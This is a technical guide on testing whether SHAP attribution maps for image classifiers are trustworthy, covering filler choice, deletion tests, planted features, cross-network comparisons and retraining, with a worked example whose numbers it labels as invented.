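The calculation should be repeated with at least two other fillers and with different patches, because even a tiny change of filler can matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found this in *AttributionLab*, using image networks whose weights they set by hand. The main network counts the pixels of certain colours to find the most common one, so they knew exactly which pixels it used. They scored each attribution method from 0 to 1 on how well its maps matched those pixels, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Integrated gradients and occlusion both passed when the baseline was the images' true background colour, a near-black with a value of 20 out of 255, but failed when it was pure black.

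LIME's performance also depended on how the image was divided into patches. It failed with one superpixel program, scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with another, and above 0.6 with a third.

The variation between seeds is a baseline for judging other changes in the map. If two seeds agree on nine of the top ten patches but two fillers agree on only three, the filler affects the map far more than noise does.

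If the SHAP explanation changes when masked regions are filled differently, the fillers may be setting up different comparisons, as black and white baselines do for a pencil sketch, or the network may be reacting to the filler itself. The user can tell which by checking the labels the network gives to partly masked images. If most of them change to something like "crossword puzzle", the network is reacting to the filler.

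A network that is weak on sketches might give masked sketches strange labels simply because it does that with most sketches. Repeating the test on images the network handles well can check for this. If the filler changes the SHAP maps for those images just as much, the masking is causing the problem, regardless of the network's accuracy.

### Mask the highest-ranked patches

The deletion test checks whether the patches a map ranks highest really affect the output:

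1. Rank the patches by their SHAP values for the wrong class's lead.
2. Mask the highest few together and record how far the lead falls.
3. Mask the same number of random patches, and repeat this with many random choices.
4. Mask the patches that another network's map ranks highest on the same image.
5. Mask the patches whose SHAP values are closest to zero.

Masking random patches shows how much of the fall comes from masking any part of the image. The other network's map shows whether the ranking is specific to this network or just picks out the object. Jain and colleagues used this control with LIME. Masking the near-zero patches should change the lead little. If the lead changes a lot, those patches probably have large effects that cancel out.

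Balfaqih and Arief's study is a good example of the random control. They trained six models to predict from 47 features whether a shipment of medical supplies would travel by air. Replacing the five features that SHAP ranked highest with their average values changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for random features. An average is an odd replacement for a yes-or-no feature such as the destination country, so they repeated the test with values drawn from real shipments, and the changes were 19.3 and 5.9 points. In all 120 combinations of model and training run, the SHAP ranking beat each of 20 random orders.

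A SHAP map can beat random patches and still be wrong in its details. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested accurate models of house prices and wine quality by shifting one feature at a time. The feature SHAP ranked highest moved the prediction more than the one it ranked lowest in 94% of cases for houses and 74% for wine. But roughly 30% of the features with near-zero SHAP values still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation. The two highest-ranked features failed to move the prediction in proportion to their SHAP values in 51% of cases for houses and 70% for wine. This last test is harsh because SHAP values measure a feature's effect relative to a baseline, not the effect of a small shift.

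A map can fail a deletion test and still be right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that if either of two patches is enough to produce the wrong label, masking only one changes nothing. Masking both together should reveal this.

The network's output may also barely respond to the image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) applied the same 17 kinds of explanation map, not including SHAP, to two detectors of AI-made pictures. On photographs that AI had partly edited, the weaker detector classified 96 out of 100 as real, and none of the maps did better than a random one. On the better detector, 12 of the 17 did. They conclude that the maps failed on the weaker detector because its output was almost constant. They also warn that failing to beat a random map does not prove that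 a map contains no information.

If no masking changes the wrong class's lead much, even when most of the image is hidden, the test can't distinguish a good SHAP map from a bad one. This could easily happen with a weak classifier.

### The dispute over masked images and retraining

Researchers disagree about whether deletion tests work, because a masked image is unlike anything the network was trained on. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) argues that this mismatch makes the scores unreliable and often favours worse maps. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) argues that predictions on unrealistic inputs should not affect an explanation's score at all.

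The hand-built networks in AttributionLab allow a direct check, because the correct ranking of attribution methods is known. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the rankings from deletion and insertion tests. These are the rank correlations:

| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Reacts unpredictably | 0.47 | 0.02 |

Deletion was therefore informative but far from reliable, and insertion was almost useless when the network reacted unpredictably. The two tests gave contradictory results in *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023). On an ordinary network for small colour photographs, integrated gradients ranked best of six methods on deletion and worst on insertion, and Grad-CAM did the reverse. The comparison did not include SHAP.

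One remedy is to retrain the network on masked images before the test, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. Nielsen and colleagues object that this tests the map on a different network from the one it explains. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the original network uses only patch A, but patch B contains the same information. After A is masked in the training images, the retrained network learns to use B and is just as accurate. A then appears unimportant in the test, although the original network depended on it completely.

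Nielsen and colleagues instead leave every pixel in place and add a faint copy of the map to the image. They rate a map higher the more it lowers the network's accuracy. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad scored best. But the test favours gradients, because a gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change affects the output fastest.

Another approach is to test only images that the network labels correctly and with high confidence. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) criticizes this because such images may not be representative. It is also useless for investigating errors, since it excludes every misclassified image.

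The objection to masked images is weaker for KernelSHAP and Partition SHAP, because they define a patch's importance by the network's outputs on masked images. A deletion test with the same filler is a fair check of whether the map describes those outputs. A test with a different filler checks whether the description still applies when the masking changes. The user needs both, because the result may depend on the filler. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced blur with the image's average colour in tests of their weaker detector, a whole family of maps went from better than random to worse, or the reverse, but Balfaqih and Arief's results hardly changed with the filler.

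### Plant a known feature

The user can also test SHAP on a network that must rely on a known part of the image. Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of birds from pairs of similar species:

1. They assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict them.
2. They altered part of every photograph with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges.
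3. They trained a network on the altered photographs. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, which was possible only by using the alteration.
4. They measured how much of each map's importance fell in the area where alterations could appear.

That share should have been close to 100%. SHAP, in the form of expected gradients, did best of the five attribution methods tested, averaging 69% for an area covering 40% of the image. A map with evenly spread importance would have scored 40%. On average, a pixel inside the area had about 3.3 times as much importance as one outside it, but 31% of the importance was still in the wrong place.

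SHAP's maps of watermarks improved fairly steadily as a network became more accurate during training, but for other alterations the trend was weak or noisy. SHAP was better at finding watermarks in larger type, although users are most likely to miss faint clues. Many of the maps, especially LIME's, marked the watermark's area more clearly when the watermark was present than when its absence was the clue.

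Zhang and colleagues object to planted features in general, because a trained network may not use them as the researchers intended. In their example, the objects in the centre and at the edge of each picture both indicated the label, and a network reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge. This would be a serious problem for a test that required a map to cover every planted object. It matters less for Zhou and colleagues' 69%, because almost all the importance should still have been inside the marked area even if the network used only one corner of the watermark.

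The hand-built networks avoid the problem altogether and reveal a weakness of DeepSHAP. Its maps passed the test when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, but failed when they scored positive and negative values separately. Neighbouring pixels of similar colour often had opposite signs. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a DeepSHAP map of a photograph, where the correct signs are unknown. Where red and blue specks appear side by side, a DeepSHAP map may therefore show the right area but the wrong signs, even if the network is perfectly accurate. The test covered only convolutional networks built for simple tasks and did not include KernelSHAP.

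Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of test as a "dry run" before explaining the real model. For a sketch classifier, the user could stamp a small mark on sketches with random labels, train a copy of the network on them, and compute its maps with the same SHAP settings. If the copy is accurate but SHAP doesn't highlight the mark, there is little reason to trust SHAP's maps of the original network. If SHAP does highlight it, the settings can detect at least one obvious feature in sketches, but they might still miss subtler ones.

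### Cross the networks and the data types

A weak network on sketches differs from a strong network on photographs in both the network's strength and the kind of image, so comparing only those two can't show which difference matters. Kuturin and colleagues faced a similar problem when they improved their detector with two changes at once. They had originally recompressed only the AI-made pictures, to match the file format of the real ones. They then put both kinds through one identical final compression and removed a set of hand-designed features. To separate the effects, they trained networks with every combination of the two changes, three times each. The identical compression accounted for the whole improvement, and removing the features made no difference on average.

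For sketches, the user should compute SHAP maps for a network that is weak on sketches and one that is strong on them, running both networks on the same sketches and on photographs. The SHAP settings must stay the same, and each of the four combinations needs dozens of images. The user should separately measure how far the maps outperform random patches in a deletion test and how widely they spread importance.

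If all the maps pass the deletion test and only the weak network's maps of sketches are scattered, the network's weakness is probably the cause. If both networks' maps fail on sketches but pass on photographs, SHAP or its filler is probably a poor fit for sketches. If the weak network's maps fail on both kinds of image, SHAP is a poor fit for that network, perhaps because the network reacts badly to masking. If both networks' maps of sketches pass but are equally scattered, the evidence in sketches may be more spread out.

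The weak network's map does not have to match the strong network's to be correct. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* argues against judging every model's explanation by the same standard, since different models may use different features. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests whether explanations can tell similarly accurate models apart.

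Researchers disagree about how to interpret differences between two models' maps. Balfaqih and Arief's six models had accuracies within four percentage points of each other, but on average two models shared only about three of their top five features (a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.44). They attribute this to real differences between the models, because the SHAP rankings had passed the deletion test. Spieker and colleagues took pairs of models with different top features and checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. For SHAP, 76% of pairs failed this check on the housing data and 66% on the wine data, about what random rankings would give. They suggest that such differences often come from the explanation method.

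Neither study settles whether the differences between the networks' maps are real. A ranking can easily beat random features in a deletion test without getting its top five exactly right. Spieker and colleagues compared only the top feature, which can change if two features are almost equally important. A user can check directly by masking each network's highest-ranked patches in the image and running both networks on the result. If the differences are real, each network's output should change more when the patches from its own map are masked.

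### Compare maps at the same fidelity

Comparing how scattered two maps are is fairer if both describe their networks equally well. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, let the user choose how often the highlighted area should preserve the network's own label. Their method works as follows:

1. For each of a set of calibration images, keep only the highest-ranked pixels and find the highest cut-off that preserves the label.
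2. Choose a single cut-off low enough to cover, for example, 95% of these images.
3. Apply it to the map of a new image, and mask everything below it.

The method produces a region of the image, and users can compare that region's size between networks. They can also apply the method to misclassified images, because it preserves the label the network assigned, correct or not.

The region sizes depend heavily on the attribution method. At the 95% level, KernelSHAP needed 93% to more than 99% of the image on average, depending on the image collection and the version of the method. On one collection of animal photographs it needed 94.5%, while FastSHAP, which trains a separate network to estimate SHAP values, needed only 24%. The standard deviation for KernelSHAP there was 22.8 percentage points, the value we would expect if the method kept the whole image 94.5% of the time and nothing the rest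 of the time. Several of the other KernelSHAP results fit the same pattern. A large average region may therefore mean only that the cut-off did not work for KernelSHAP, not that the network used the whole image.

For expected gradients on photographs of dogs and cats, one version of the method also missed its 95% target, preserving the label in only 78.7% of cases. This may be because the method assumes that a region that preserves the label will still do so when it grows, but the added pixels can make the network predict another class.

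The guarantee also requires calibration images of the same kind as the new one, and it holds only on average. If 10% of the images are misclassified and the method fails only on those, a method that succeeds on 95% of all images would succeed on only 50% of the misclassified ones. Anyone explaining misclassified sketches should therefore calibrate the method on misclassified sketches.

### Retrain on the data type

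The last test is to train the network further on sketches until it handles them well, then compute the maps again with the same SHAP settings. If the network's weakness made the maps scattered, they should become less scattered as accuracy rises. Computing maps at several points during training makes this easier to see than comparing only before and after.

The retrained network is a different function, so its map can't show whether the original map was right. Even if the new map clearly highlights the ears, the old network may not have used them. Retraining can also change how a network responds to masking, especially if the training images include blank areas or black squares, so the maps might become clearer because SHAP fits the new network better. Running the deletion test before and after retraining helps to separate a better fit from a better model. If the old map already passed, poor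 fit is unlikely to have been the main problem.

Retraining can alter a map even if accuracy stays the same. When Balfaqih and Arief trained the same kinds of model 20 times on different samples of the data, the top-five overlap between runs was 0.80 and 0.76 for the two most accurate kinds, but only 0.38 for a small neural network. The test therefore needs several copies retrained on sketches and, as a control, several others trained for equally long on more photographs. Only a change that appears in the first group but not the second can be due to learning about sketches.

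### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A network classifies 90% of photographs correctly but only 31% of sketches. It labels a sketch of a bicycle "spider web", which gets a raw score 1.8 higher than "bicycle". The user divides the sketch into 64 patches, 40 of which contain lines, and runs KernelSHAP without its ten-feature limit, replacing hidden patches with black. The resulting map is a scatter of red and blue patches.

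**Repeating the calculation.** With the default 2,176 model runs, maps from different seeds share, on average, five of the ten patches with the highest SHAP values. The largest standard error is 8% of the range of SHAP values. With 16 times as many runs, the largest standard error falls to 2% and the maps share nine of the ten patches. Some specks disappear, but the map is still scattered.

**Checking the sum.** "Spider web" leads by 1.1 when everything is masked, and the SHAP values add 0.7, giving the correct total of 1.8. KernelSHAP always passes this check, but the base value is still informative because it shows that more than half of the lead exists before any of the sketch is visible.

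**Changing the masking.** With white filler, the lead on the fully masked image is only 0.1, and the SHAP values add up to 1.7. The white-filler map shares only three of its ten highest patches with the black-filler map, but eight with a map that uses blur. The black filler therefore caused much of the original map. The white-filler map is steadier but still hard to read, with its highest patches spread over the wheels, the frame and some stray marks.

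**Masking the highest-ranked patches.** Replacing blank paper with white changes nothing, so the user picks the random patches only from the 40 that contain lines. Otherwise the control would be too easy to beat. With white filler, these are the effects of masking ten patches:

| Patches masked | Fall in the lead of "spider web" |
|---|---|
| Highest in the white-filler map | 1.3 |
| Highest in the black-filler map | 0.5 |
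| Highest in a sketch-trained network's map | 0.6 |
| Random patches with lines, average of 200 choices | 0.4 |
| Random patches with lines, largest of 200 choices | 0.9 |

The SHAP values of the ten highest patches in the white-filler map add up to 1.4, close to the 1.3 by which the lead actually falls when those patches are masked. Masking the same patches with blur lowers the lead by 1.1. The white-filler map passes the test, but the black-filler map does little better than chance.

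To plant a feature, the user trains a copy of the network on sketches with random labels and adds a small stamp to the sketches in one class. The stamp covers 6% of the image. SHAP assigns it 78% of the importance when masked areas are filled with white and 35% when they are filled with black.

**Crossing the networks and data types.** The user switches to blur, which suits both sketches and photographs, and explains each network's lead for its own label over the closest rival. These are averages over 100 images:

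| Network and images | Fall, ten highest patches | Fall, ten random patches | Patches holding half the importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network, misclassified sketches | 1.2 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Sketch network, same sketches | 3.8 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Photograph network, photographs | 3.5 | 0.9 | 7 |

All three sets of maps do at least three times better than random patches, but the photograph network's maps of sketches are about twice as spread out as the others. On photographs that this network misclassifies, half the importance lies in nine patches, so misclassification explains only part of the extra spread.

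**Retraining.** The user trains five copies of the photograph network on sketches. Their accuracy on sketches rises to 76%, and half the importance now lies in seven patches instead of 14. In five other copies, trained for the same length of time on photographs, half the importance lies in 13 patches.

The original map was confusing both because black filler made it a poor fit and because the network relied weakly on many parts of the sketch, as a better filler then showed.

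### From results to causes

A single test rarely identifies the cause, but some combinations of results are informative:

| Results | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Specks move between seeds and fade with more runs, leaving a clear map | Poor fit, from sampling noise |
| The map changes far more between fillers than between seeds, even on images the network handles well | Poor fit, from masking |
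| A DeepSHAP map fails the sum check, or disagrees with exact values for a few large patches and the same background images | Poor fit, from the DeepSHAP shortcut or an unsupported layer |
| The map is stable and passes the deletion test with several fillers, and maps become clearer with a stronger network, on familiar images and after retraining | Weak model |
| The first map fails, and a map with better settings passes but stays scattered until the network is retrained | Both |
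| The map passes, but a strong network's map of the same image is just as scattered | Probably neither: the image may be ambiguous, or its evidence spread out |
| No masking changes the output much | Undecided, because the deletion test has nothing to measure |
| The map passes with one filler and fails with another, and SHAP finds a planted feature only some of the time | Undecided |
| Retraining makes the map clearer, but the original map failed the deletion test with every filler | Undecided, because retraining may have improved the network, SHAP's fit or both |
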